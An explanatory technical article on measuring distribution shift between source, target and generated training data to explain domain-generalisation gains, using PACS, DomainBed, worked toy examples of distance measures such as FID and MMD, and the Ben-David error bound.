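# Measuring distribution shift between source, target and synthetic data to explain why a generalisation method helps

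## What is being compared: source, target and synthetic data

Machine-learning models are often used on data that differ from their training data, and they usually lose accuracy as a result. Researchers call this difference distribution shift. A distribution is, loosely, how often each kind of example turns up, and it has shifted if those frequencies differ between training and use. Researchers have proposed many methods to recover some of the lost accuracy, and a growing number of these add generated examples to the training set. Measuring how far apart the datasets are is one way to find out why such a method works, when it does.

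In *Cross Domain Generative Augmentation* (2023), Hemati, Beitollahi and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs, paintings and cartoons of seven kinds of thing (dogs, guitars, houses and so on), then tested it on sketches of the same things. It labelled 79.3% of the sketches correctly. They then used an image generator to redraw every training picture as a photograph, a painting and a cartoon, added the results to the training set and trained again. Accuracy on sketches rose to 84.8%, although neither training set contained any sketches. Similar methods had worked well on sketches before. In *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization* (2020), restyled copies of the training images brought their largest gain on sketches, and in *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021), learned image transformations beat every baseline on sketches by nearly seven points.

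Accuracy may rise because some of the new pictures resemble sketches, because the new pictures are merely varied, or because the second classifier is better on all kinds of pictures, including sketches.

### Three datasets and the distances between them

Source data are the real labelled examples that a model learns from. They often come from several domains, which are groups of data with a common origin or style, such as photographs. Target data are the data the model is tested or used on, and their distribution differs from that of the source data. Synthetic data are extra training examples produced by a generative model or by transforming source examples.

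The usual baseline is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or plain training, which chooses the classifier f that minimises the average loss (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) over the n training examples, where ℓ is the penalty for predicting f(xᵢ) when the label is yᵢ. A method's gain is its accuracy on the target minus that of ERM trained on the source data. In the sketch example, the gain is 5.5 points.

Comparing the three datasets in pairs gives three distances. The distance from source to target measures how hard the original problem was. The distance from synthetic to target measures how closely the generated pictures resemble sketches, and the distance from source to synthetic measures how much new material the generator added.

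The model trains on source and synthetic data together, so none of these distances is quite the one needed to explain a gain. Let S, T and G be the source, target and generated distributions, and let α be the synthetic share of the training set. Adding synthetic data changes the training distribution from S to the mixture M = (1 − α)S + αG, so we should compare the distance from S to T with the distance from M to T. In the sketch example, the generator makes three new pictures for every real one, so α is 3/4.

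Pairwise distances can mislead, as a toy example shows. Suppose the target is half shaded drawings and half outlines, while the source is all shaded drawings. Define the distance between two datasets as the share of examples in one that would have to be swapped to match the other's proportions. The source is then 1/2 away from the target. If the generator produces only outlines, the synthetic set is also 1/2 away, which looks like no improvement, yet an equal mixture of source and synthetic data matches the target exactly. If the generator produces only shaded drawings, the synthetic set is again 1/2 away from the target, and so is the mixture.

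In the standard benchmark for this work, the ERM baseline already trains on images that have been randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured, with one in ten turned grey. A "before" distance measured from untouched photographs therefore describes a training set that the baseline never used.

### What can shift

Let x be an input and y its label. Their joint distribution P(x, y) is the product of P(x), how often each input occurs, and P(y|x), how likely each label is given that input.

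Under covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on images of dogs on grass and then given an image of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The correct label is still "dog", but the training data had no images like it.

Under label shift, the class frequencies P(y) change, but the distribution of inputs within each class, P(x|y), stays the same. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives a pandemic as an example. The disease produces the same symptoms as before, but more people have it, so a patient with those symptoms is more likely to have the disease.

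Under concept shift, the distribution of labels for a given input changes. The same survey describes certain patchy patterns on chest X-rays that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and might label COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) gives a simpler example, in which the cut-off for a "positive" result goes up and some examples that used to be positive become negative, although nothing about them has changed. Tamang and colleagues also count the arrival of new classes as concept shift. This definition is broader than most research on generalisation needs, since its benchmarks keep the classes fixed.

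The categories overlap. In the pandemic example, P(y|x) changes too, because the same symptoms now carry a different probability of disease. Label shift is distinct because the distribution of inputs within each class, P(x|y), stays the same. In the moved-threshold example, the inputs are unchanged, so any distance computed from inputs alone will be zero, however many labels have flipped.

A change in P(x) can also be mild or drastic, depending on whether the source and target have the same support, the set of inputs that a distribution can produce. If the source is nine parts photographs to one part sketches and the target is the reverse, both have the same support and only the proportions differ. Giving the sketches more weight in training would correct that. If the source contains no sketches, there are none to reweight. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*,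 Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) distinguish groups that appear in new proportions from groups absent from training, and study the latter. Unlike reweighting, adding data can in principle extend the support of the training set.

Whether two supports overlap depends on how the images are represented. Raw pixels are a poor representation because shifting a photograph slightly to the left changes almost every pixel value. Most measurements therefore use an embedding, the list of numbers by which a trained network represents an input. A classifier f typically has the form f = w ∘ φ, where the network φ maps an image to its embedding and w predicts the label from that embedding. If φ discards colour information, a colour photograph and its grey copy have the same embedding. The distance between photographs and sketches therefore depends on the network used to measure it, and a different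 network may rank the same datasets differently.

### With and without target data

Domain generalisation means training on one or more source domains to do well on a target domain that contributes nothing to training. Domain adaptation is easier because unlabelled target data are available during training. Textbook treatments of covariate shift address adaptation. For example, *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) assumes the distribution of target inputs is known. One can then measure the distance from source to target first and use it to design the method.

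A domain generalisation method may not use the target data. A researcher who holds that data back for the final test can still measure its distance from the source data afterwards, to understand the result. The restriction covers only the data that the experimenter supplies for training, not the data that a pretrained network or image generator was trained on earlier. Teterwak and colleagues raise the possibility that pretraining sets of hundreds of millions of images already contain the target domains.

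### PACS and DomainBed

The sketches in the opening example come from PACS, a dataset of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches that Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) assembled for *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*. It has 9,991 images in seven classes: dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. *Fuse and Attend* (2022) lists 1,670 photographs, 2,048 paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches, so a model with sketches as its target trains on 6,062 images and is tested on a domain nearly two-thirds that size. The images came from Google Images and three existing collections, one of photographs, one of sketches and one of both.

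Li and colleagues built PACS because they thought the older benchmarks were too easy. On VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs, a network trained on the other domains scored on average 10.0 points below one trained within the test domain. On PACS the drop was 20.2 points. They also compared the average embeddings of source and target domains, an early example of measuring shift alongside loss of accuracy. The shift was larger in PACS too, but two datasets can't establish much of a relationship between shift and accuracy.

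Their case for sketches was that some kinds of image are scarce, so one can't collect more. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, were less convinced. They remarked that someone who wanted to classify cartoons would label a small set of them, and suggested medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic task. PACS is still in use, partly because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz included it in DomainBed, the test suite released with their paper.

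DomainBed runs every method under the same conditions. Its first release had seven datasets (PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita, DomainNet and two made from handwritten digits, Rotated MNIST and Colored MNIST), nine methods including ERM, and three rules for choosing a model. Each domain takes a turn as the target while the rest serve as sources. For each method and target, DomainBed tries 20 random settings of the hyperparameters, which are values such as learning rate that training does not set. The study was repeated three times, which meant training 45,900 networks. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warned that researchers may credit a method with differences that uneven tuning produced. They did not claim to have refuted earlier work, and allowed that some methods might still overtake ERM with the same larger network, strong augmentation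 and careful tuning.

In Colored MNIST, the link between image and label changes from domain to domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that in the other six datasets, the domain changes how the images look but probably does not affect their correct labels.

### Three ways of choosing a model

A search over 20 settings produces 20 models, and researchers have to choose which model's accuracy to report. With ordinary data, they choose the model that does best on a validation set, which is kept out of training but resembles the test data. In domain generalisation, no such set is legitimately available, and DomainBed's three rules for choosing a model each handle this problem differently.

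Validation on source domains sets aside part of every source domain and picks the model most accurate on the pooled held-out data. This assumes that the target resembles the sources. Holding out one source domain means training on the others, testing on the one left out, repeating this for each source, and then retraining on all of them with the best settings. This assumes that the target is drawn from the same pool of domains as the sources. Validation on the target picks the model that does best on target examples. Researchers call it the oracle because it uses data that should be unavailable. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow it only 20 queries per method and no early stopping, and even then do not regard it as a valid benchmark.

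The choice changes the quantity that wants explaining. These are the accuracies on sketches that Hemati and colleagues list for ERM and for their generated images:

| Rule for choosing the model | ERM | With generated images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation on source domains | 79.3 | 84.8 | 5.5 |
| Holding out one source domain | 74.8 | 82.5 | 7.7 |
| Validation on the target (oracle) | 82.7 | 86.2 | 3.5 |

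The baseline moves by 7.9 points between rules, which is more than any of the gains. In other cases, whether there is a gain depends on the rule. Invariant risk minimisation is a method for learning an embedding on which the same linear classifier is best in every domain. On Colored MNIST, it scores 51.8% against 52.0% for ERM under validation on source domains, 36.3% against 34.2% with one source domain held out, and 70.2% against 58.5% under the oracle.

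*Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) gives a reason to distrust oracle selection in comparisons, which is that a method with more hyperparameters and training tricks has more freedom to fit the target. Source validation leaks no target information, but it may select poor models. In *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022), models that scored high on the validation set often did poorly on the target, probably because the validation images share the misleading regularities of the training images. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) uses source validation for fairness but says it may not be the best guide. Source validation still seems preferable for testing whether a gain is real, although some of the gain may arise because the method's good models are easier to find.

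### Five explanations, and what it takes to be one

Five accounts of a gain recur in the literature.

- The added data bring the training mixture closer to the target.
- The added data are varied, and variety in any direction stops the model from relying on quirks of the source domains.
- The method happens to suit the type of shift at hand, whether that is new features in the target or familiar features whose link with the label has changed.
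- Pretraining had already taught the network about images like those in the target, and the method preserves or draws out that knowledge.
- The method makes the classifier more accurate everywhere, on held-out source data too, and target accuracy rises along with the rest.

Each account involves something that can be measured, and some measured change will nearly always accompany a gain. Adding some 18,000 generated images to 6,000 real ones, for example, alters almost any statistic of the training set. A distance that falls while accuracy rises is therefore only correlated with the gain. To explain the gain, the distance should track its size across many methods and targets, including cases where a method did harm, and the researcher should have decided how to compute the distance before looking at target accuracy. An experiment would be better evidence. If closeness to the target is the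 cause, accuracy should rise when the added images are moved closer to the target with their number and variety fixed, and it should stay roughly the same when their variety changes but their distance does not.

An explanation can also be right about only part of a gain. On PACS as a whole, Hemati and colleagues report 85.5% accuracy for ERM, 87.5% with pictures generated within each image's own domain, and 88.5% with pictures generated across domains. Two of the three points of improvement therefore come without any attempt to bridge the domains. The margins of error on the last two figures, 0.6 and 0.5, are large relative to the remaining point.

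## How the distance between two datasets is measured

Most of the five explanations depend on a distance between datasets, which researchers can measure in many ways. Different measures can give conflicting results, so it helps to try them all on an example small enough to work out by hand.

Suppose each example is a single number instead of an image. Source, synthetic and target examples follow normal distributions (bell curves) with means 0, 1 and 2 respectively, all with variance 1, so the generator shifts the mean halfway from source to target. The model trains on an equal mixture of source and synthetic examples.

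### Total variation

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of inputs. For distributions P and Q with densities p and q, TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½∫|p(x) − q(x)|dx, where the maximum is over all sets A. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The swapping distance in the earlier example of shaded drawings and outlines was total variation.

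The gap is widest for the set of all points where one density exceeds the other. The source and target curves cross at 1, halfway between their means. The region below 1 contains 84.1% of source examples and 15.9% of target examples, so the total variation is 0.68.

The mixture and target densities cross where ½ + ½e^(x − 1/2) = e^(2x − 2), at x ≈ 1.21. The source has 88.6% of its examples below this point and the synthetic data has 58.2%, so the mixture has 73.4%, compared with 21.4% for the target. The total variation distance between the mixture and the target is the difference, 0.52. For synthetic data alone, the distance to the target would be 0.38.

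Total variation detects any difference in the inputs, but it is hard to estimate. Two images almost never have the same embedding, so a naive comparison of two finite samples shows no overlap and gives a distance of 1, even if both samples came from the same distribution. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) note in *A theory of learning from different domains* that total variation can't be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. They replace the maximum over all sets with a maximum over the sets that a limited family of classifiers can pick out.

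### The domain classifier and the proxy A-distance

In practice, measuring this distance means training a domain classifier. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) pools equal numbers of examples from both datasets, labels each with its origin, shuffles them, and holds some out. It then trains a classifier on the remaining examples to predict the origin labels, and uses the classifier's accuracy on the held-out examples as the measurement. An accuracy near one half means the classifier can't distinguish the datasets.

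Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, prove that with unlimited data this accuracy cannot exceed ½∫max{p(x), q(x)}dx. (They separate diversity shift from correlation shift using the features such a classifier learns.) Since max{p, q} is the average of p and q plus half of |p − q|, the limit equals (1 + TV)/2. The limit is 0.84 for source against target and 0.76 for the mixture against the target. Classifying every point above 1 as target, and the rest as source, achieves the 0.84.

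Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2006), in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, rescale the classifier's error ε into the proxy A-distance, 2(1 − 2ε). This distance is 0 when the classifier guesses at random and 2 when it makes no mistakes. The best possible classifier has ε = (1 − TV)/2, so its proxy A-distance is twice the total variation (TV), or 1.37 for the source and 1.04 for the mixture. A weaker classifier gives a smaller value, so the measured distance is a lower bound on the true difference, apart from sampling noise.

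When the datasets don't differ, the classifier's accuracy on n test examples varies around one half with variance 1/(4n), according to *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022). With 200 test examples the standard deviation is 3.5 points, so an accuracy of 57% is weak evidence of any shift. Unequal dataset sizes can also make accuracy misleading. On the full PACS dataset, a classifier that always answers "not a sketch" is right 61% of the time.

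A more serious limitation is that accuracy has a ceiling. A decent network can probably tell photographs from sketches almost without error, and may still do so after a generator has made the training data much more sketch-like. It may also rely on something irrelevant to the task, such as file compression. High accuracy therefore shows that the datasets differ, but not that the difference would hurt a classifier of dogs and guitars.

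### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares similarities within each dataset with similarities between them. It needs a kernel k(x, y), a function that scores how alike two examples are. Its square is

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)],

where X and X′ are independent examples from one dataset, Y and Y′ are independent examples from the other, and E denotes an average.

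A common kernel in one dimension is k(x, y) = e^(−(x − y)²/2), which is 1 when x and y are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With this kernel, the average similarity is 0.577 between two source examples, 0.577 between two target examples and 0.296 between a source and a target example, so MMD² = 0.577 + 0.577 − 2(0.296) = 0.56. Replacing the source with the mixture gives 0.533 + 0.577 − 2(0.393) = 0.33.

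The differences MMD can detect depend on the kernel. With k(x, y) = xy, MMD reduces to the difference in means, so two distributions with equal means but very different spreads have distance zero. If the kernel is "characteristic", a condition set out in *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023), only identical distributions have distance zero. The bell-shaped kernel above is characteristic, but its width still matters in practice because a very narrow kernel makes all images look unrelated and a very wide one makes them all look the same.

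The standard estimate, given in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026), leaves out comparisons of an example with itself. It is unbiased, which is an advantage over FID. Small samples make it noisy but do not raise or lower it on average.

### Wasserstein distance and labelled datasets

Total variation and classifier accuracy depend on overlap, so they stop changing once the overlap is gone. If the target mean were 10 instead of 2, the best domain classifier would distinguish the training mixture from the target with more than 99.99% accuracy, whether the synthetic mean was 1 or 2. The Wasserstein distance, which comes from optimal transport theory, is the least average distance that the examples of one dataset would have to move to turn it into the other, so it still changes when the synthetic mean moves.

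In one dimension, sorting both samples and pairing them in order, smallest with smallest, gives the plan with the shortest average move. Every source example moves 2 to the right to reach the target, so the distance is 2. Averaging the squared moves instead gives 4. The average move from the mixture to the target is 1.5.

In many dimensions there is no such sorting order, and the distance is much harder to compute and estimate. *MIND* (Berthet, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids these problems by projecting the embeddings onto a few hundred random directions, sorting along each direction and averaging the results. This is called the sliced Wasserstein distance.

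None of the measures so far uses the labels, so all of them would miss the moved threshold described earlier. *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport* (Alvarez-Melis and Fusi, 2020) includes labels by treating each one as the distribution of the inputs that carry it. The squared distance between two labelled examples, (x, y) and (x′, y′), is then the squared distance between x and x′ plus the squared Wasserstein distance between class y in one dataset and class y′ in the other. The optimal transport dataset distance comes from the plan for moving one dataset onto the other that minimises the average squared distance between matched examples.

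Suppose two datasets contain the same source examples, with mean 0, but examples count as positive above 0 in the first dataset and above 1 in the second. The average positive example goes from 0.80 to 1.53 and the average negative example from −0.80 to −0.29. Both classes have moved, so the dataset distance is above zero.

*Dataset Dynamics via Gradient Flows in Probability Space* (2020) explains that the method does not require the two datasets to have the same classes, or even a known correspondence between their classes. This has a drawback in domain generalisation. If two datasets are identical and the "dog" and "horse" labels are swapped in one of them, the dataset distance stays at zero, because the same two groups of images are still there under other names. A distance computed class by class would detect the swap. Zverev, Koepke and Henriques (2025), in *On the Dangers of Bootstrapping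 Generation for Continual Learning and Beyond*, use such a distance, FID averaged over the classes, alongside the dataset distance.

The dataset distance also takes a lot of computation. To reduce this, Alvarez-Melis and Fusi approximate each class by a normal distribution. *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that this approximation keeps only the mean and covariance of each class.

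### Fréchet Inception Distance

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is the usual score for image generators. It passes both sets of images through Inception-v3, a network trained to recognise the thousand classes of ImageNet, which turns each image into 2,048 numbers. It then summarises each set by the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of those numbers:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2)).

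Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For two normal distributions, the formula gives exactly the squared Wasserstein distance. In one dimension it simplifies to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation.

The squared Fréchet distance from source to target is (0 − 2)² + (1 − 1)² = 4. The mixture has mean 0.5 and variance 1.25, of which 1 comes from the spread within each half and 0.25 from the gap between the halves. Its standard deviation is therefore 1.118, and its squared distance to the target is (0.5 − 2)² + (1.118 − 1)² = 2.25 + 0.014 = 2.26.

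| Compared with the target | Source | Synthetic | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Best domain-classifier accuracy | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Proxy A-distance | 1.37 | 0.77 | 1.04 |
| MMD² | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Wasserstein distance | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Squared Fréchet distance | 4 | 1 | 2.26 |

Adding synthetic data lowers the Fréchet figure by 43% but total variation by only 24%. Most of that difference arises because the Fréchet figure is squared. Its square root falls from 2 to 1.50, a drop of 25%, and MMD behaves the same way. Percentage reductions in FID therefore look larger than they should next to reductions in other measures.

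FID detects only changes in the average embedding and in how the features spread and vary together. For example, a distribution that is 1 half the time and 3 the other half has mean 2 and variance 1, the same as the real target. The Fréchet distance between the two is therefore zero, even though they have very different shapes.

Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, produced the same failure with images. Starting from 512 images of random noise, Chen adjusted the pixels until the mean and covariance of their Inception embeddings matched those of ImageNet. The images still looked like noise, yet their FID was 24.7, while 512 held-out real ImageNet images scored 58.6 (lower is meant to be better). No ordinary generator would produce such images, but the experiment shows that a low FID cannot establish that two datasets are alike. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) reports that the Inception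 embeddings of real images fail tests of normality, so the mean and covariance leave out some information even in ordinary use.

Most proposed replacements for FID address one fault each. The kernel inception distance (KID) applies MMD with a cubic kernel to the same embeddings, so it compares statistics only up to third order. Berthet and colleagues' sliced distance, MIND, is zero only when the distributions are identical. In their tests, it separated generated from real images with 5,000 examples, while FID needed more than 10,000. But MMD detected small distortions as well as MIND did, so the case for replacing FID is stronger than the case for choosing MIND. Chen's ZID combines six statistics, tests whether the difference could be due to chance, and can indicate whether the generated set is more or less spread out than the real one. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* keeps FID and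 divides it among directions in the embedding to show which features account for it.

### Sample size

The FID of 58.6 between real images and other real images is mostly due to sample size. Means and covariances computed from a finite sample contain errors, and FID counts those errors as distance. *Multimodal Taxonomic Conditioning for Generative Plankton Imagery* (Ivanova, Göksu and Pugeault, 2026) reports an FID of 10.98 between two samples of 3,000 real plankton images with no image in common. The two generators whose scores it discusses had FIDs of 19.17 and 22.43. Those scores come from much larger sets, so subtracting 10.98 from them to correct for sampling error would be wrong.

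In theory the excess shrinks roughly as a/n, where n is the number of images and a depends on the data. Chen's figures for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, fit this well. The FID between real samples was 24.3 with 2,000 images in each and 1.99 with 25,000. If F is the FID without the excess, solving F + a/2,000 = 24.3 and F + a/25,000 = 1.99 gives a ≈ 48,500 and F ≈ 0.05, close to the correct value of zero.

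FID∞ applies this idea by computing FID at several sample sizes and extrapolating to infinitely many images. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for normal data the worst-case bias of plain FID scales as d²/n, where n is the number of samples and d is the number of dimensions; d² is about 4.2 million for Inception. The paper's new estimators cancel more of the bias, and one was about as accurate with 10,000 ImageNet images as FID∞ was with 50,000.

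PACS has only 1,670 photographs, fewer than the 2,048 dimensions of the embedding, so the covariance matrix of their embeddings is singular (it has zero variance in some directions). Each of the seven classes has about 240 photographs on average, so a per-class FID would be mostly noise and bias.

In the sketch example, the generated images make the training set four times the size of the source. The larger set has a smaller bias, so its FID to the sketches can fall, and seem to explain a gain, even if the generated images are no closer to sketches than the originals were. Comparing random subsets of equal size removes most of this effect, but perhaps not all of it, because the bias also depends on the distribution being measured. Computing FID between two random halves of the target gives the value to expect at that sample size when the distributions are the same.

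### Near-duplicates, precision and recall

A single distance cannot show whether the added data are unrealistic or only lack variety, and it gives little information about individual images. Nearest-neighbour methods assess each image separately.

The simplest measure counts the target images whose closest training image is within some threshold distance. These near-duplicates may mean that target images have leaked into training, through the generator or otherwise. The count also depends on the size of the training set, because a larger set has closer neighbours by chance. In the running example, about 5 of 1,000 source examples lie within 0.05 of the target's mean, compared with about 54 of 10,000 drawn from the same distribution. The threshold should therefore come from pairs of real images known to be distinct, drawn from sets of the same size, and someone should look at the pairs it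 flags. Even then, the count is a poor measure of shift, because a generator can produce excellent sketches without copying any.

Precision measures how realistic generated images are, and recall measures how much of the variety in the real images they cover. The usual method draws a ball around each real image's embedding, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball built the same way around the generated images. A related measure, coverage, is the share of real images whose own ball contains at least one generated image. For domain generalisation, the target set replaces the real images and the training set replaces the generated ones.

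We can take each normal distribution's range to be the interval that holds its middle 95%, instead of using balls. The source's range runs from −1.96 to 1.96 and contains 48% of target examples, so recall is 48%. Adding the synthetic range, −0.96 to 2.96, raises recall to 83%. Precision, the share of training examples inside the target's range, rises from 48% for the source to 66% for the mixture. Recall rises more because source examples outside the target's range still lower precision but don't affect recall.

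These measures also have weaknesses. An isolated real image gets a huge ball, and any image that falls inside it counts as realistic. The measures also assess breadth relative to a reference set, which is different from how varied the dataset is in itself.

Precision, which measures realism, and recall, which measures breadth, help to explain FID's behaviour. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) generated images with between 15 and 50 refinement steps and compared them with six real datasets. More steps generally made individual images better. FID improved on the two face datasets but got worse on three broad collections of everyday images. On CelebA-HQ (celebrity faces), precision accounted for 95% of the variation in FID and recall for almost none. On COCO (everyday scenes), recall accounted for 83% and precision for 68%. Replacing Inception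 or the Fréchet formula didn't remove the dependence on the dataset. A fall in FID may therefore reflect greater realism on one target dataset and greater breadth on another.

### The choice of embedding

The choice of embedding can change the result as much as the choice of formula. Multiplying every number in the running example by 3 raises the squared Fréchet distance from source to target from 4 to 36 but leaves total variation at 0.68. FIDs computed on embeddings from different networks are therefore not on the same scale.

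An embedding that discards information can change which dataset appears closer to the target. Suppose a network represents each number x by its distance from 1, |x − 1|. The source and target are mirror images around 1, so they become identical and the total variation between them is 0. The synthetic data, centred on 1, have a total variation of 0.21 from the target, so they appear further from it than the source does.

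A small distance between source and target does not guarantee a low error on the target, as a 2006 text experiment by Ben-David and colleagues shows. The task was to label words by part of speech, with financial news as source and biomedical abstracts as target. With the original features, the proxy A-distance was 1.796, close to the maximum of 2. A random projection to 200 dimensions cut it to 0.223, and a representation learned from unlabelled text of both kinds cut it to 0.211. Despite these similar distances, the tagger's error on the target was 56.1% with the random projection and 21.6% with the learned representation. The random projection had blurred the differences between nouns and verbs as well as those between the domains.

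For images, the features usually come from Inception, from CLIP, which learns by matching images to captions, or from DINO-type networks, which learn from images without labels. Inception's features suit images like those in ImageNet. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) reviews evidence that Inception-based scores can mislead on faces, and there is little reason to expect them to do better on sketches. CLIP and DINO don't depend on ImageNet's classes, but *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) argues that they also tend to ignore texture and sharpness. Much of the difference between a photograph and a painting is texture, so a distance that ignores it would understate the shift for a classifier that relies on texture, but could be about right for one that doesn't.

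The embedding of the classifier under study is the most relevant to its errors, but it changes with the method. Some methods train the network to align its embeddings of different domains, so a small distance in that embedding shows only that the training worked. A fixed network that the method does not use gives a fairer comparison, and agreement between two such networks is more convincing than a result from one.

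Papers often show embeddings as t-SNE plots, coloured by domain. t-SNE arranges the points in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close, and it adjusts what counts as close to the local density around each point. The sizes of clusters and the gaps between them are therefore not to scale, and they change with the settings and the random starting positions. A plot in which generated images fill the space between photographs and sketches may suggest that they also lie between the two in the original embeddings, but this has to be checked using those embeddings.

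The final table compares how the measures respond to missing support. Suppose 95% of the target is the same as the source and 5% is a kind of image that the source lacks.

| Measure | Data needed | Uses class labels? | Sensitivity to the missing 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | The true distributions, or counts in a few groups | No | Exactly 0.05 |
| Domain classifier and proxy A-distance | Equal samples of both, split for training and testing | No | Best accuracy is only 52.5%, which is easy to miss |
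| MMD | Samples of both and a kernel | No | Low, since MMD² is 1/400 of its value for the new images alone |
| Wasserstein distance | Samples of both, many in high dimensions | No | 5% of the distance from the source to the new images |
| Optimal transport dataset distance | Labelled samples of both | Yes | As for Wasserstein, plus any change in the classes |
| FID | Thousands of images from each, preferably tens of thousands | Only in the per-class version | Only through changes in mean and covariance |
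| Near-duplicate counts | Individual images from both and a threshold | No | Almost none, since most target images have no near-duplicate anyway |
| Precision and recall | Samples of both, of similar size | No | Direct, since recall falls by up to 5 points and precision barely moves |

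## The view that a method helps by bringing training data closer to the target

The simplest explanation for the gain on sketches is that the generated pictures make the training data more like sketches, and a theorem supports this view.

### A bound on the target error

Ben-David and colleagues proved the theorem in 2010 for tasks with two classes. Take a family of classifiers, such as all linear ones, and any member h of that family. If ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are its error rates on the source and the target, then

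ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ.

Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some share of the source inputs and some share of the target inputs. The divergence d(S, T) is twice the largest gap between those shares for any pair, so it runs from 0 to 2. It does not depend on labels, and the proxy A-distance gives a rough estimate of it that is usually too low. The best joint error, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that a single classifier in the family can achieve. If λ is large, no classifier in the family does well on both domains, so low source error does not imply low target error.

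The proof is short. Let h₀ be the classifier that achieves λ.

1. On the target, h can be wrong only where h₀ is wrong or where the two disagree. Its target error is therefore at most ε_T(h₀) plus their rate of disagreement on the target.
2. By the definition of the divergence, they disagree on the target at most ½d(S, T) more often than on the source.
3. They disagree on a source example only if one of them is wrong there, so their rate of disagreement on the source is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h₀).

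Adding these up gives the bound, because ε_S(h₀) + ε_T(h₀) = λ.

The bell curves from the previous section show how a smaller divergence lowers the bound. Suppose the correct label in every dataset is "positive" for numbers above 1, and the family consists of all cut-offs. The correct cut-off belongs to the family, so λ is 0. Half the divergence equals the total variation here, because the set that best separates the curves is everything below some point, and two cut-offs can disagree on exactly such a set. Suppose also that training produces a cut-off of 1.5, which mislabels the numbers between 1 and 1.5. The theorem holds for any training distribution, so we can replace the source with the mixture of source and synthetic data.

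| | Source as training data | Equal mixture as training data |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the training distribution | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Half the divergence from the target | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Best joint error λ | 0 | 0 |
| Upper limit on target error | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Actual target error | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The synthetic data lower the limit by 11 points. But both columns describe the same classifier, so its actual error is 15% in both.

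### The case for closeness

The theorem extends to added data. For several training sources, Ben-David and colleagues prove one bound that averages the sources' separate distances from the target and another that uses the distance between their mixture and the target. In the earlier toy example, the generator made only outlines. If the classifiers can tell outlines from shaded drawings, the source and the synthetic set each have a divergence of 1 from the target, so the average is 1, but the divergence of their equal mixture is 0. The mixture bound can therefore reflect the benefit of synthetic data that supplies what the source lacks, even when that data is no closer to the target than the source is.

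However, a single classifier now has to do well on both the target and the whole mixture, including the generated images. Suppose three quarters of the training set is generated and a tenth of the generated images have the wrong label. A classifier that is right about every real image is then wrong on 7.5% of the mixture, so λ can rise from 0 to 0.075. Le, Akmeliawati and Carneiro (2021), in *Domain Generalisation with Domain Augmented Supervised Contrastive Learning (Student Abstract)*, warned that transforming images can make their labels wrong, as when a handwritten digit is flipped, and can also increase the distance to the target. They limited the strength of each transformation and trained the network to give images of the same class similar embeddings, whatever their domain. With AlexNet, an early image network, accuracy on PACS sketches rose from 61.1% to 72.8%. Because they changed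 the data and the training objective together and reported no distances, this result is compatible with the theory but does not test it.

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, refined an earlier version of the bound. They extended the divergence to other losses, such as squared error, and called the result the discrepancy distance. For two-class error it equals ½d(S, T). If h_S and h_T are the best classifiers in the family for the source and the target, their bound becomes

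ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h_T) + P_S(h ≠ h_S) + ½d(S, T) + P_S(h_S ≠ h_T),

where P_S is the rate of disagreement on the source. Suppose that one classifier is best for both domains, that it is wrong on 10% of each, and that training finds it. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues is then 30% plus half the divergence, and the refined bound is 10% plus half the divergence. Neither is smaller in every case, and both contain the same divergence.

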